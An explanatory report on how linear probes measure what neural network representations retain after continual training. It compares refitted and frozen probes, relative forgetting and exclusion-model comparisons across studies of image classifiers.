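# Linear probes as a test of what a network's representations retain after continual training

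## Continual training, forgetting and the linear probe

Continual training means training one neural network on a sequence of tasks or datasets, with little or no access to the earlier ones. Its best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network's accuracy on earlier tasks often collapses after it trains on a new one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the frozen network's internal activations to test whether a label can still be read from them. A probe often scores far higher than the network's own output on tasks the network appears to have forgotten. Many researchers conclude that the internal representation survived, but the strength of that conclusion depends on what the probe measures.

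McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on another drastically forgot the first, even after only a little training on the second. The extent of the forgetting was a surprise. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. A lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, because the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

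Companies mostly avoid forgetting by retraining from scratch on old and new data, which is expensive. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of texts is a common form of continual training today. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that here too, output behaviour changes long before the representations do.

### Backbone, head and task settings

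Most probe studies use image classifiers, which can be divided into a backbone and a head. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the representation. The head is the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) writes the representation of an image x as f(x; θ_B), where θ_B are the backbone's parameters. In its setup, all tasks share the backbone, but each has its own linear head. Training on task 6 changes θ_B but not the head for task 1, which then receives representations it was not fitted to.

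Separate heads work only if the network is given the task each image belongs to. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) sorted benchmarks by whether they provide this information. The usual illustration is Split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs.

- In the task-incremental setting the network receives the identity of the pair and only has to choose within it, say between 0 and 1.
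- In the domain-incremental setting the pair is unknown, but the form of the answer never changes: even or odd.
- In the class-incremental setting the network must choose among all ten digits.

In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network first learns to tell pianos from guitars, then saxophones from violins. Under the task-incremental rules, it never has to tell a piano from a violin. Probe studies mostly follow these rules. Hess and colleagues do so on purpose, since adding the classes of every new task would make the test harder at each step and muddle the comparison. As a result, a good score for pianos against guitars doesn't show whether the network's representations of pianos and violins have become hard to tell apart.

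A handful of training methods recur in this literature:

- Plain fine-tuning continues training on the new task's data alone, with no measure against forgetting.
- Replay stores some examples of earlier tasks and mixes them into later training.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) records the outputs of the old network on the new task's images and penalises the network for departing from them.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a quadratic penalty for moving each weight away from its old value, larger for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.
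- Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) trains the backbone to give images of the same class similar representations and images of different classes dissimilar ones. It produces no classifying head, so someone has to fit one afterwards.

### The linear probe

Linear probes come from work on networks that train only once. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wanted to know how suitable the features at each layer were for classification. For a layer with activations h they fitted

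softmax(W h + b),

where W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the classes. Only W and b change during the fit. No gradient passes back into the network, so the measurement leaves the network as it was, and Alain and Bengio suggest thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points. Fitting such a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss is also a convex problem, which means that the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

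On ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the probe's validation error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The classes become more linearly separable with depth, meaning that flat boundaries divide them better. The amount of information about the label can't increase, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw file data. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph is useful to a person in danger. When a probe's accuracy falls, the label has become harder to read linearly, but a more powerful classifier might still find it.

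### Measuring forgetting step by step

To turn the probe into a measure of forgetting, researchers apply it repeatedly along a training sequence.

1. Train the network on the tasks in order and save a checkpoint after each.
2. Pick a checkpoint and an old task, and freeze the backbone.
3. Pass the old task's training images through the backbone and collect their representations, usually from the layer just before the head.
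4. Fit a new linear classifier, starting from random weights, to these representations and their labels.
5. Score that classifier on the old task's held-out test images.
6. Do the same at other checkpoints and compare the scores.

*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) follows this recipe and stores the representations after a single pass, so the network has to compute them only once per checkpoint. Papers differ in how they fit the probe. Hess and colleagues train each probe for 100 passes over the data and lower the step size three times. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use 20 passes and a different optimiser for most of their benchmarks. Both methods approximate the best possible linear classifier, so a difference of about a point between papers shouldn't carry much weight.

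Step 4 uses the labelled training data of the old task, often all of it. Plain fine-tuning does not use these data after the old task ends. The probe score therefore measures what someone could recover from the network using the old data, while the network itself still gives the wrong answers.

Write LP(i,j) for the test accuracy on task j of a probe fitted to the checkpoint after task i, and OUT(i,j) for the output accuracy, the accuracy of the network with its own head, on the same task at the same checkpoint. Davari and colleagues define representation forgetting as the fall in probe accuracy between the end of a task's training and a later checkpoint. For task a and a later checkpoint b this is

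LP(a,a) − LP(b,a).

Read literally, the subscripts in their formula suggest a classifier fitted to the data of task b, but their text makes clear that both classifiers are trained on the data of task a. In one of their tests, which split the CIFAR-10 photographs into two tasks, output accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to under 64%, while representation forgetting was 5.7 points.

The two scores also differ before training on a task begins. OUT(i,j) is at chance when i is smaller than j, because the head for task j is still random. LP(i,j) can already be well above chance, since features learned from earlier tasks may suit the new one. A high probe score late in the sequence therefore doesn't necessarily reflect what the network retained from training on task j.

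### Two units that change places

A backbone with only two units illustrates the gap between output accuracy and probe accuracy. Suppose that after task 1 every photograph of a cat gives the representation (2, 0) and every photograph of a dog gives (0, 2). The head subtracts the second number from the first and outputs "cat" when the result is positive, so it classifies every photograph correctly.

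The network then trains on task 2 with a new head. Nothing in that training requires the two units to keep their roles. Suppose they swap, so that cats now give (0, 2) and dogs give (2, 0). The old head computes −2 for every cat and answers "dog". Its accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. A newly fitted probe subtracts in the opposite order and scores 100%, so representation forgetting is zero. This is a simplified version of an argument by Davari and colleagues, who point out that permuting the features fed to the heads produces total forgetting by the usual measure without any loss of knowledge about the data. Rotating or stretching the representation would also leave the best linear probe just as accurate.

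Training on task 2 might instead make both units respond equally to cats and dogs. Every photograph then gives (2, 2), and no classifier can separate the two animals.

| After task 2 | Cats | Dogs | Old head | Newly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 100% | 100% |
| Units swapped | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0% | 100% |
| Classes merged | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 50% | 50% |

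The probe in the last column is a refitted probe, which researchers fit afresh at every checkpoint. Its score shows whether the label is still linearly readable. Researchers fit a frozen probe once, at the end of task 1, and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints, so its score shows whether the label is still readable in the same way. In the two-unit network, a frozen probe would learn the same subtraction as the head, and the swap would reduce its accuracy just as much. Papers that report "probe accuracy" without specifying the type of probe can seem to contradict each other when they don't.

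In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on ten tasks in turn and, after every phase, compared each task's original head with a newly fitted one. They call the difference in performance between the two heads "misalignment" and use "forgetting" only for the drop that remains even with the new head. Under these definitions, the swap causes only misalignment, while the merger causes only forgetting.

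Linear realignment is an intermediate test. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fit a linear map W h + b that minimizes the squared distance between a later checkpoint's mapped representations and those of the same images at the earlier checkpoint, then apply the frozen probe to the mapped representations. In the two-unit case, the map swaps the units back and the frozen probe returns to 100%. After the merger, the representations no longer contain the information a map would need to restore the probe's accuracy.

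### What "the structure is kept" can mean

Papers on this subject often say that continual training preserved the structure of a representation. This can mean at least three claims of different strength, and each needs its own test.

The weakest claim is that some linear boundary still separates the cats from the dogs. A refitted probe tests this directly, and the swapped network passes.

A stronger claim is that the features keep the same coordinates, so anything that used them before can still use them. Testing this requires a frozen probe, and the swapped network fails the test. If a frozen probe keeps its score, the classes are still separable, because the old boundary still separates them. But a refitted probe can keep its score even if the coordinates have changed, so its score doesn't show whether they have.

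When people say knowledge is preserved, they often also mean that the same finer features, such as ear shape or snout length, still exist and that the network still uses them. Accuracy on class labels can't establish this. For example, the backbone might separate cats from dogs by ear shape after task 1, and task 2 might then overwrite ear shape but add a fur-texture feature that separates them equally well. A refitted probe would score the same at both checkpoints, even though the feature behind the first score is gone. Even a frozen probe wouldn't detect the change if the same unit came to encode fur texture.

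To test retention in much more detail than a class probe allows, Filus and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the earlier checkpoint's representations. This second network encodes each representation as a few active units from a large dictionary, and they treat those units as stand-ins for concepts. At later checkpoints, they check whether each unit still becomes active, whether realignment restores it, and whether a classifier can predict its former activity from the new representation. Like a class probe, this test measures only what can be decoded from the representation, and the network may no longer use that information.

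Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate the two matters mathematically. They describe feature i as a direction φ_i in the space of activations and define its allocated capacity as

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²,

where the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including i itself. C_i equals 1 when the direction overlaps with no other, and shrinks as other features crowd in. A second quantity, γ_i = w · φ_i, measures how strongly a reader with weights w relies on the feature.

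In the cats and dogs example, the head's weights are w = (1, −1), and the cat feature starts out along (1, 0), with C = 1 and γ = 1. After the swap, the cat feature lies along (0, 1). Its capacity C is still 1 because it is encoded as cleanly as before, but γ is now −1 because the old head reads it with the wrong sign. After the merger, C falls to 1/2 and γ to 0. Both features then lie along (1, 1), so no adjustment to the head can separate them.

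A linear probe has its own weights w, fitted to detect a feature, so it doesn't show what the network's later layers do with that feature. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the feature from the representation and checking whether the network's output changes.

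## Refitted probes on sequences of image tasks

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups froze part of a continually trained image classifier, refitted the rest and recovered much of the accuracy the network had lost. They usually concluded that representations forget little and that most of the damage is near the output. Later comparisons changed that conclusion. Hess and colleagues reproduced the gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy, but found that the representation and the output tend to lose similar shares of what they gained from a task.

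### Retraining the upper layers

Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020), in *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, trained a network on five tasks of two classes each, with a single head for all ten classes. They then froze everything up to a chosen layer, reset the layers above it to random weights, and retrained all of those layers, rather than just a linear classifier, on the data of all five tasks together. They compared the result with a network trained on all the data at once. Because some tasks are harder than others, they rotated the task order and averaged over the five orders.

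On the MNIST digits, the retrained network did worse than the jointly trained one only at the output layer. Plain fine-tuning had ruined the network's answers, but refitting the last layer repaired them. On harder images, the gap began earlier in the network, at the fourth of six measuring points on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs, and at the second on CIFAR-10. On both sets it grew towards the output. Murata and colleagues called the forgetting at shallow layers "non-negligible", so one of the earliest of these studies doesn't support a general claim that representations survive.

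Their test is more lenient than a before-and-after comparison with linear probes, because retraining several layers can recover information that no linear boundary could separate. It is also stricter, because a layer that never learned good features for a task falls short of the jointly trained network just as a layer that forgot them does.

Murata and colleagues also found that measures against forgetting work mainly near the output. LwF reduced the loss at the fifth measuring point but didn't restore the accuracy of the network's own answers, while replay helped with both. No method did much better than plain fine-tuning close to the layer where the loss began. In the middle layers of the CIFAR-10 network, replay helped on the first task but did worse on later ones, so preserving some of the old information hindered new learning.

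Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran more kinds of tests on three network designs, but used only two tasks: five classes of CIFAR-10, then the other five. They compared each layer before and after the second task using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two sets of activations are from 0 to 1. The lower layers hardly changed and the upper layers changed a great deal.

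A layer can change without being damaged, so the paper's interventions are more informative. Freezing the lowest layers during task 2 barely reduced accuracy on task 2, which means that those layers had little need to change. After task 2, resetting the top blocks of the network to their weights from the end of task 1 sharply raised accuracy on task 1, while resetting the bottom blocks helped much less. The researchers also kept the lower layers as they were after task 2 and retrained the upper ones on task 1. Retraining the last couple of stages restored nearly all the accuracy, and in some cases the network became more accurate on task 1 than it had been before task 2.

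The appendix also contains a linear probe, fitted to activations from many stages of the network at once.

| Accuracy on task 1 | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before task 2 | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network after task 2 | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear model on activations after task 2 | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear model on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

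For ResNet and VGG, the linear model came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy. Before task 2, a linear model of this kind put most of its weight on the final layers. Afterwards it relied more on earlier layers, which partly explains how it recovered the accuracy despite the damage. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore showed that the network as a whole still contained the information, which is a weaker result than showing that the last layer did.

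### Four longer sequences

Davari and colleagues took the question to longer sequences and fitted their probes mostly to the last layer. Their paper contains the best-known statement of the optimistic view, that under plain fine-tuning representations undergo "minimal forgetting" in many commonly studied cases. They trained networks on four sequences:

- ImageNet, followed by MIT Scenes (67 kinds of indoor scene), CUB (200 bird species) and Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower)
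- CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes
- MiniImageNet, a smaller selection of ImageNet classes, split into twenty tasks
- ImageNet32, which is ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, split into 200 tasks of five classes

They compared plain fine-tuning with LwF, EWC and replay. For the replay runs they stored either 5 or 20 images per class.

When a ResNet-18 trained on the full sequence with small images, its output accuracy on ImageNet fell much further than its probe accuracy. In a second set of runs, with full-sized images, a VGG-16 scored 71.6% on ImageNet before it trained on anything else, and then learned either the birds or the scenes.

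| ImageNet accuracy | Output after CUB | Probe after CUB | Output after Scenes | Probe after Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.9% | 64.5% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| LwF | 63.6% | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.0% |
| EWC, weak penalty | 50.8% | 64.0% | 54.6% | 65.9% |
| EWC, strong penalty | 60.3% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 68.5% |

LwF beats plain fine-tuning by about 12 points in output accuracy, but in probe accuracy it leads by only 2.7 points after CUB and 1.6 after Scenes. Davari and colleagues conclude that LwF keeps no more ImageNet knowledge than fine-tuning does. That conclusion is a little too strong. If the original head was close to the best linear classifier, the representation lost 5.2 points of probe accuracy with fine-tuning on Scenes and 3.6 with LwF, so LwF prevented roughly a third of a small loss.

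EWC with the strong penalty kept the ImageNet representation best but made the network worse at learning new tasks. In the ResNet-18 runs, it reached 42.1% on Scenes, against 56.9% for fine-tuning. The losses in this sequence may also be small because the three later datasets have only 2,040 to 6,033 images each, the ResNet-18 runs used a very low learning rate, and the researchers stopped training early on each new dataset.

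On CIFAR-100 the later tasks are as large as the first, and the drops in accuracy are bigger. A ResNet-18 scored 82.2% on the first task right after learning it. After all ten tasks, its output accuracy on that task was 20.8%, about twice the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A refitted probe scored 64.8%, which is far better than the output but still 17 points below the original score, more than a minimal loss.

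The differences between methods were also smaller on the probe measure. Replay with 20 stored images per class finished at 61.3% on the output measure, 40 points ahead of fine-tuning, and at 76.0% on the probe measure, 11 points ahead. Much of replay's apparent advantage therefore came from keeping the old head matched to the representation.

Davari and colleagues tried a classifier that needs much less old data than the full probe, on a network trained with SupCon. After the last task, they averaged the representations of five images from each old class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. This classifier reached 48.0% on the first task, while a linear probe with the full training set reached 70.4% on a network trained the same way. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers differ in kind as well as in data, but it suggests that a good part of the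 probe's score depends on having thousands of labelled examples. The five-image classifier still beat LwF's own output (36.2%) and came close to replay with five images per class (52.1%).

For MiniImageNet and ImageNet32, the results are curves for the first task. On MiniImageNet, the gap between fine-tuning and the specialised methods was again much smaller when measured with the probe than with output accuracy. Replay with the larger store began to decline late in that sequence, even though it kept retraining on images from the first task. Over the 200 tasks of ImageNet32, fine-tuning started behind LwF and caught up towards the end.

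### Whether larger networks forget less

Davari and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 sequence using a ResNet-18 with wider layers and the much deeper ResNet-101. All three networks in the table were trained with plain fine-tuning.

| Accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task | Output after task 1 | Output after ten tasks | Probe after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, width 32 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
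| ResNet-18, width 128 | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-101, width 32 | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

Network size appears to make no difference to output accuracy. Ramasesh and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from output accuracy on their two-task sequence, varying the number of parameters by roughly a factor of ten. Larger networks do appear to retain more when measured with the probe. The drop in probe accuracy from its level right after task 1 shrinks from 17.4 points to 12.8 with the wider network and to 15.0 with the deeper one.

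A larger network's classes can stay easier to separate than a smaller network's even if its old head becomes just as useless. Part of the wide network's gain may come from the probe, since a wider layer gives it more features to use. But the wide network was only 1.1 points better right after task 1, so this effect could explain the whole difference only if it were larger after forgetting than before.

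### The two-task result by layer

Davari and colleagues also repeated Ramasesh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, fitting a probe to each block of the network. The ResNet's output accuracy on task 1 fell from about 85% to 63.64% after task 2.

| ResNet block | Probe after task 1 | Probe after task 2 | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 63.54% | 64.62% | +1.08 | 0.97 |
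| 1 | 68.24% | 69.50% | +1.26 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.62% | 71.34% | −0.28 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.64% | 76.52% | −1.12 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.06% | 78.98% | −1.08 | 0.31 |
| 5 (nearest the output) | 85.82% | 80.10% | −5.72 | 0.22 |

Davari and colleagues took the last column from Ramasesh and colleagues and did not measure CKA on their own networks, so the columns match only approximately. But the contrast in the last block is too large to be explained by the difference in networks. A CKA of 0.22 suggests that the representation had become almost unrecognisable, yet a new linear classifier lost less than six points of accuracy. Some changes lower CKA even though a refitted probe can adjust to them. CKA also doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. In block 1, it fell to 0.93 while the probe's accuracy rose.

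Davari and colleagues read the table as evidence that forgetting is mild even at the top of the network, but comparing neighbouring blocks shows a larger loss in the last block. After training on task 1, the probe on the last block scored 5.8 points higher on that task than the probe on block 4. After task 2, it scored only 1.1 points higher. Training on the new task therefore removed about four fifths of what the last block had contributed to the old one. The last block's probe still scored 80%, mainly because the earlier blocks had already made the old classes largely separable.

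The same pattern is clearer in the VGG network. Its output accuracy fell to 57.88%, and the accuracy of the probe on its last block fell from 81.54% to 75.48%. The probe on the block before it scored 75.68% after task 2, so the last block no longer made the classes easier to separate.

### Contrastive training

The flattest curves in the paper come from two contrastive methods, SupCon and SimCLR. SimCLR uses no class labels and trains the backbone to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations and different photographs dissimilar ones. Neither method produces a classification head, so both have only probe scores.

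On CIFAR-100, SimCLR had a lower first-task score than the methods that use labels. It dropped once, after the second task, and then stayed nearly flat, while plain fine-tuning and LwF kept declining for several tasks. SimCLR also stayed flat on the 200-task sequence. SupCon started high, dropped, and then slowly recovered. By the end of the 200 tasks, it had overtaken replay with five images per class, although it stored no old images.

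Davari and colleagues say that SupCon also overtakes LwF. It did in the ImageNet sequence, but on CIFAR-100 the final first-task scores were too close to show which was better (70.4% for SupCon and 70.1% for LwF), and with the wider network LwF was ahead by half a point.

The recovery in the SupCon curve affects how to interpret all the others. The network saw no images from task 1 between task 2 and task 10, so the improvement must come from the later tasks, which taught it features that also happen to separate the old classes. Davari and colleagues call this positive backward transfer. But if later tasks can raise a curve, a flat curve may reflect steady forgetting and steady new learning that roughly cancel out, and the probe's score alone can't separate the two.

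### Starting from half of ImageNet

In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim and Han (2023) tested a network that had more learned knowledge that it could forget. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five further groups of 100. After each stage, they froze the backbone and refitted the classifier on the full training data for all 1,000 classes, including those the network had not yet been trained on.

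Under plain fine-tuning, this score fell from 60.4% after the first 500 classes to 52.2% at the end, so the representation got worse even though the network had seen twice as many classes. It got worse even with 20 stored images of each earlier class mixed into training, which makes Kim and Han's version of fine-tuning a weak form of replay in this report's terms. An older class-incremental method, iCaRL, lost almost as much, from 61.8% to 53.9%.

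The net figure understates the forgetting because the network also learned from the five later groups. Kim and Han broke the score down by group and found that accuracy on each new group peaked right after the network trained on it and then dropped. For comparison, they trained networks on all the classes seen so far at once. The accuracy of these networks rose from 60.4% to 70.8% as groups were added, so the continually trained backbone ended 18.6 points below the same design trained on all the classes together.

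Refitting the classifier still recovered about 20 points over the fine-tuned network's own final accuracy of 31.5%, which is consistent with a gap between probe and output. But the results contradict the idea that the representation is mostly preserved. The difference from Davari and colleagues' ImageNet results probably has several causes. Kim and Han's probe had to separate 1,000 classes drawn from old and new tasks together. Their network also trained for 120 passes over each new group at a high starting learning rate, while Davari and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained gently on a few thousand images at a time.

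The scores of five newer methods, including LUCIR and AFC, barely changed, starting between 62.1% and 62.9% and ending between 62.6% and 63.5%. Kim and Han argue that these networks kept the old features by learning almost nothing new. To test this, they froze the backbone after the first 500 classes and trained only the classifier from then on. This trivial method reached a final output accuracy of 60.5%, better than every existing method they compared except DER, which adds a whole new backbone at each stage. *Towards More Diverse Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* similarly reports that most leading methods did not change the representation much, and that some ended with a worse one than a naive baseline did.

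### What the design leaves out

Davari and colleagues do not report how well a probe would have scored before the network trained on the task. For the first task, that baseline would be the probe's score on a backbone with random weights. Ramasesh and colleagues ran a control of this kind, in which a linear model on an untrained ResNet scored 42.0% on five classes, where guessing would give 20%. Without such a figure for CIFAR-100, we can't tell how much of the final 64.8% comes from the network's training on task 1.

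Davari and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They also ran the CIFAR-100 sequence online, showing the network each example only once. Right after task 1, a ResNet-18's output accuracy on that task was only 18.6%. After nine more tasks, a probe on the same classes scored 39.8%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a probe fitted right after task 1 would probably also have beaten 18.6%. But the network had barely learned the task at that point, so retention can hardly explain the 39.8%.

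*Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (2022) raised a related worry at about the same time, that retesting on past tasks can confuse how well a network learns representations with how much it forgets. The practice has continued. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), probe accuracy on the first task falls from 61.6% to 46.8% while output accuracy drops to zero. The paper counts this as 76% retention, which is the second probe accuracy divided by the first. By this measure, retention reaches zero only when probe accuracy does, but a probe on a useless representation would still score at chance.

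Davari and colleagues also omit the class-incremental setting, which they list as a limitation. As in the example of the piano and the violin, their per-task probes can't show whether classes from different tasks have come to overlap. In an appendix, they fit a single probe to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 after every task, and SupCon again came close to replay with five images per class. But that probe also covers classes from future tasks, so new learning can raise its score and hide forgetting. Murata and colleagues, and Kim and Han, by contrast, trained their networks class-incrementally and tested all the classes together.

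## Comparison with networks that never learned the task

Suppose a network learns to tell five kinds of object apart and then trains on a dozen other tasks, and a refitted probe still scores 72% on the original five. That score may not reflect memory of the original task, because a network that trained only on the dozen others might score 72% as well. Photographs share edges, textures and shapes, so training on some of them helps with others. To find out how much of the score comes from the old training, researchers have to compare the network with one that never had it. Hess and colleagues made this comparison and found that almost none of the probe's accuracy at the end of a long sequence of tasks depended on training on the old task.

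### Nineteen tasks in sequence and one held out

Hess and colleagues randomly divided the 100 classes of MiniImageNet into twenty tasks of five. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on nineteen of these tasks in turn, making 50 passes over each and using no method to prevent forgetting. They held out the twentieth task to test how well the representation suited a new task. Some sets of five classes are much harder than others, so they repeated the experiment with five random splits and averaged the results.

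Probe accuracy on task 6 rose slowly while the network trained on tasks 1 to 5, rose sharply when it trained on task 6, and fell afterwards. In the same network, probe accuracy on the held-out task kept rising without any large drop. Hess and colleagues call this rise "knowledge accumulation" and measure it relative to the accuracy of a probe on the untrained network.

One of the five splits shows why the two are connected. In that split, task 6 consisted of Newfoundland dogs, Salukis, pencil boxes, trifles and garbage trucks. The network trained on dalmatians and Gordon setters in task 2, komondors in task 7 and miniature poodles in task 8, so it could have learned a lot about dogs without training on task 6.

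### Relative forgetting

Representation forgetting counts only how far probe accuracy falls after a task. Hess and colleagues divide that fall by how far accuracy rose while the network trained on the task:

relative forgetting = [r(j,j) − r(j+n,j)] / [r(j,j) − r(j−1,j)].

Here j is the task, n is the number of tasks the network has trained on since, and r is either probe accuracy LP or output accuracy OUT. A value of 0 means the network kept the whole gain, and 1 means accuracy is back where it was before task j. The value exceeds 1 if accuracy drops below that starting point, and it is negative if later tasks raise accuracy above its level right after task j.

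The numbers in this example are invented. With five classes, guessing gives 0.20.

| Invented accuracies | Before the task | Just after | Later | Absolute loss | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.15 = 0.87 |
| Network's own head | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.65 = 0.97 |

In absolute terms, the head's accuracy fell almost five times as much as the probe's. But training on the task had added only 0.15 to the probe's accuracy, and 0.13 of that was later lost. The probe gained less than the head from training because a new head starts at chance, while a probe can already use features learned from earlier tasks.

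The measured results for task 6 look much like this example. The output lost far more accuracy than the probe in absolute terms, but both lost nearly everything they had gained. For later tasks, the representation's relative forgetting was at least as high as the output's. For the early tasks, especially task 1, the probe's relative forgetting instead levelled off after one or two more tasks, while the output's kept rising towards 1.

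Dividing by the gain makes the result erratic when the gain is small. If a probe rises from 0.84 to 0.85 during a task and later drops to 0.82, relative forgetting is 3, although the probe has lost only three points of accuracy. The measure also requires the score from before the task, which Davari and colleagues did not report, so it can't be calculated for their CIFAR-100 results.

### The exclusion model

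The exception for early tasks may arise because the network kept something specific to those tasks, or because later tasks taught it features that work equally well for the early ones. Relative forgetting can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares the late network with an earlier version of itself that had not yet trained on the later tasks.

Hess and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the exclusion model, on the same sequence with task j left out. They then fitted probes for task j to both networks and took the difference:

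EXC(i,j) = LP(i,j) of the full network − LP(i,j) of the exclusion model.

Before task j, the two networks have had the same training, and the difference stays near zero. Right after task j, the exclusion model has not changed, so the difference is roughly what the full network gained from the task. Both networks then train on the same tasks.

| Task | Full network's lead right after the task | Lead after all 19 tasks |
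|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.132 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.140 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.130 | 0.005 |
| 9 | 0.153 | 0.012 |

Task 1 had the largest lead at the start and the smallest at the end. A network that began its training with task 2 did just as well on task 1 late in training, so the probe's good late score was not a sign of memory specific to task 1.

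The two measures can differ widely. In an invented example, probe accuracy on task 1 is 0.50 for the untrained network, 0.74 right after training on the task and 0.68 at the end. Relative forgetting is 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25, so the network seems to have kept three quarters of what it learned. But if the exclusion model also ends at 0.68, training on task 1 made no difference to the final score.

Hess and colleagues say that a subtle difference may remain at the end, but that their errors are too large to be sure. All nine final leads are positive, and their average is 0.010, about 7% of the average initial lead, which hints at a small lasting trace. But the nine leads come from the same five continually trained networks, so they are not independent. The full network also trained on one more task than each exclusion model, and an extra task of any kind might raise accuracy slightly.

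A lead of zero over a network that never learned task 1 shows only that the final score would have been about the same without task 1. It doesn't prove that the network erased what it learned from that task. Features from task 1 could have survived because later tasks kept using them, or the network could have lost them and learned them again. The two networks could also reach the same accuracy with different features.

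The result also depends on how much the tasks have in common. Random groups of classes from one photograph collection overlap a great deal, so the exclusion model can learn many features from the other tasks that are useful for the one it never saw. If tasks shared nothing, later training could not make up for what the network forgot, and Hess and colleagues would expect relative forgetting in the representation to approach 1, as it does at the output.

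They checked the main findings in several other ways. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, the trends were the same but sometimes weaker. They attributed the weaker trends to the shorter sequence. Replacing the linear probe with a classifier based on the 20 most similar training images gave lower scores but the same pattern.

Hess and colleagues also tested SupCon and Barlow Twins, two training methods that don't produce a classifying head. SupCon's probe curves had looked stable in Davari and colleagues' work. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, trains on pairs of altered images without labels, but it discourages different units from duplicating each other. SupCon behaved much like ordinary supervised training, with a peak after each task and a decline afterwards. Barlow Twins gained less from each task and more from the sequence as a whole. For both methods, the average lead over the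 exclusion model shrank to almost zero by the end. The features they learn may be more similar across tasks, so that later training keeps producing the features learned earlier. Hess and colleagues do not call this forgetting catastrophic, because these methods have no output accuracy to compare it with.

Starting from good features didn't prevent forgetting either. When Hess and colleagues started with a network trained on all of ImageNet, probe accuracy was high at first, but the network quickly lost its general features. They suspect that later training didn't restore these features because no five-class task can teach what took a thousand classes to learn. Similarly, Kim and Han found that a network that started with 500 ImageNet classes got worse.

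### The dispute about unseen tasks

*Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* had reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2022. Zhang, Dou and Wu tested checkpoints on tasks held out of the training sequence, not on old tasks. They trained each checkpoint further on a held-out task and measured accuracy on that task's test images. They repeated this with six amounts of training data, from 50 to 1,600 images, and averaged the results to reduce noise.

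This score differs from a linear probe's, although Hess and colleagues list the paper among the probing studies. The further training changes the whole network, so the score measures how good a starting point the network is for new learning. A feature might help that learning even if no linear classifier could use it right away.

In an experiment on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the network trained on eighteen tasks in sequence, and two were held out. Its score on the held-out tasks kept rising as it trained on more tasks, though more slowly than when it trained on all tasks together. The experiment also included standard methods for reducing forgetting.

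| Accuracy after 18 TinyImageNet tasks | Old tasks, own output | Unseen tasks, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 39.9% | 58.6% |
| EWC (online version) | 33.5% | 58.6% |
| Replay, 2,000 stored images | 60.1% | 59.7% |
| Gating adapters | 45.5% | 61.0% |

Replay improved accuracy on old tasks by 20 points but the unseen-task score by only one. The paper concludes from results like these that representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are "largely separate issues". If so, people who want a good general representation and no longer need the old tasks could ignore forgetting.

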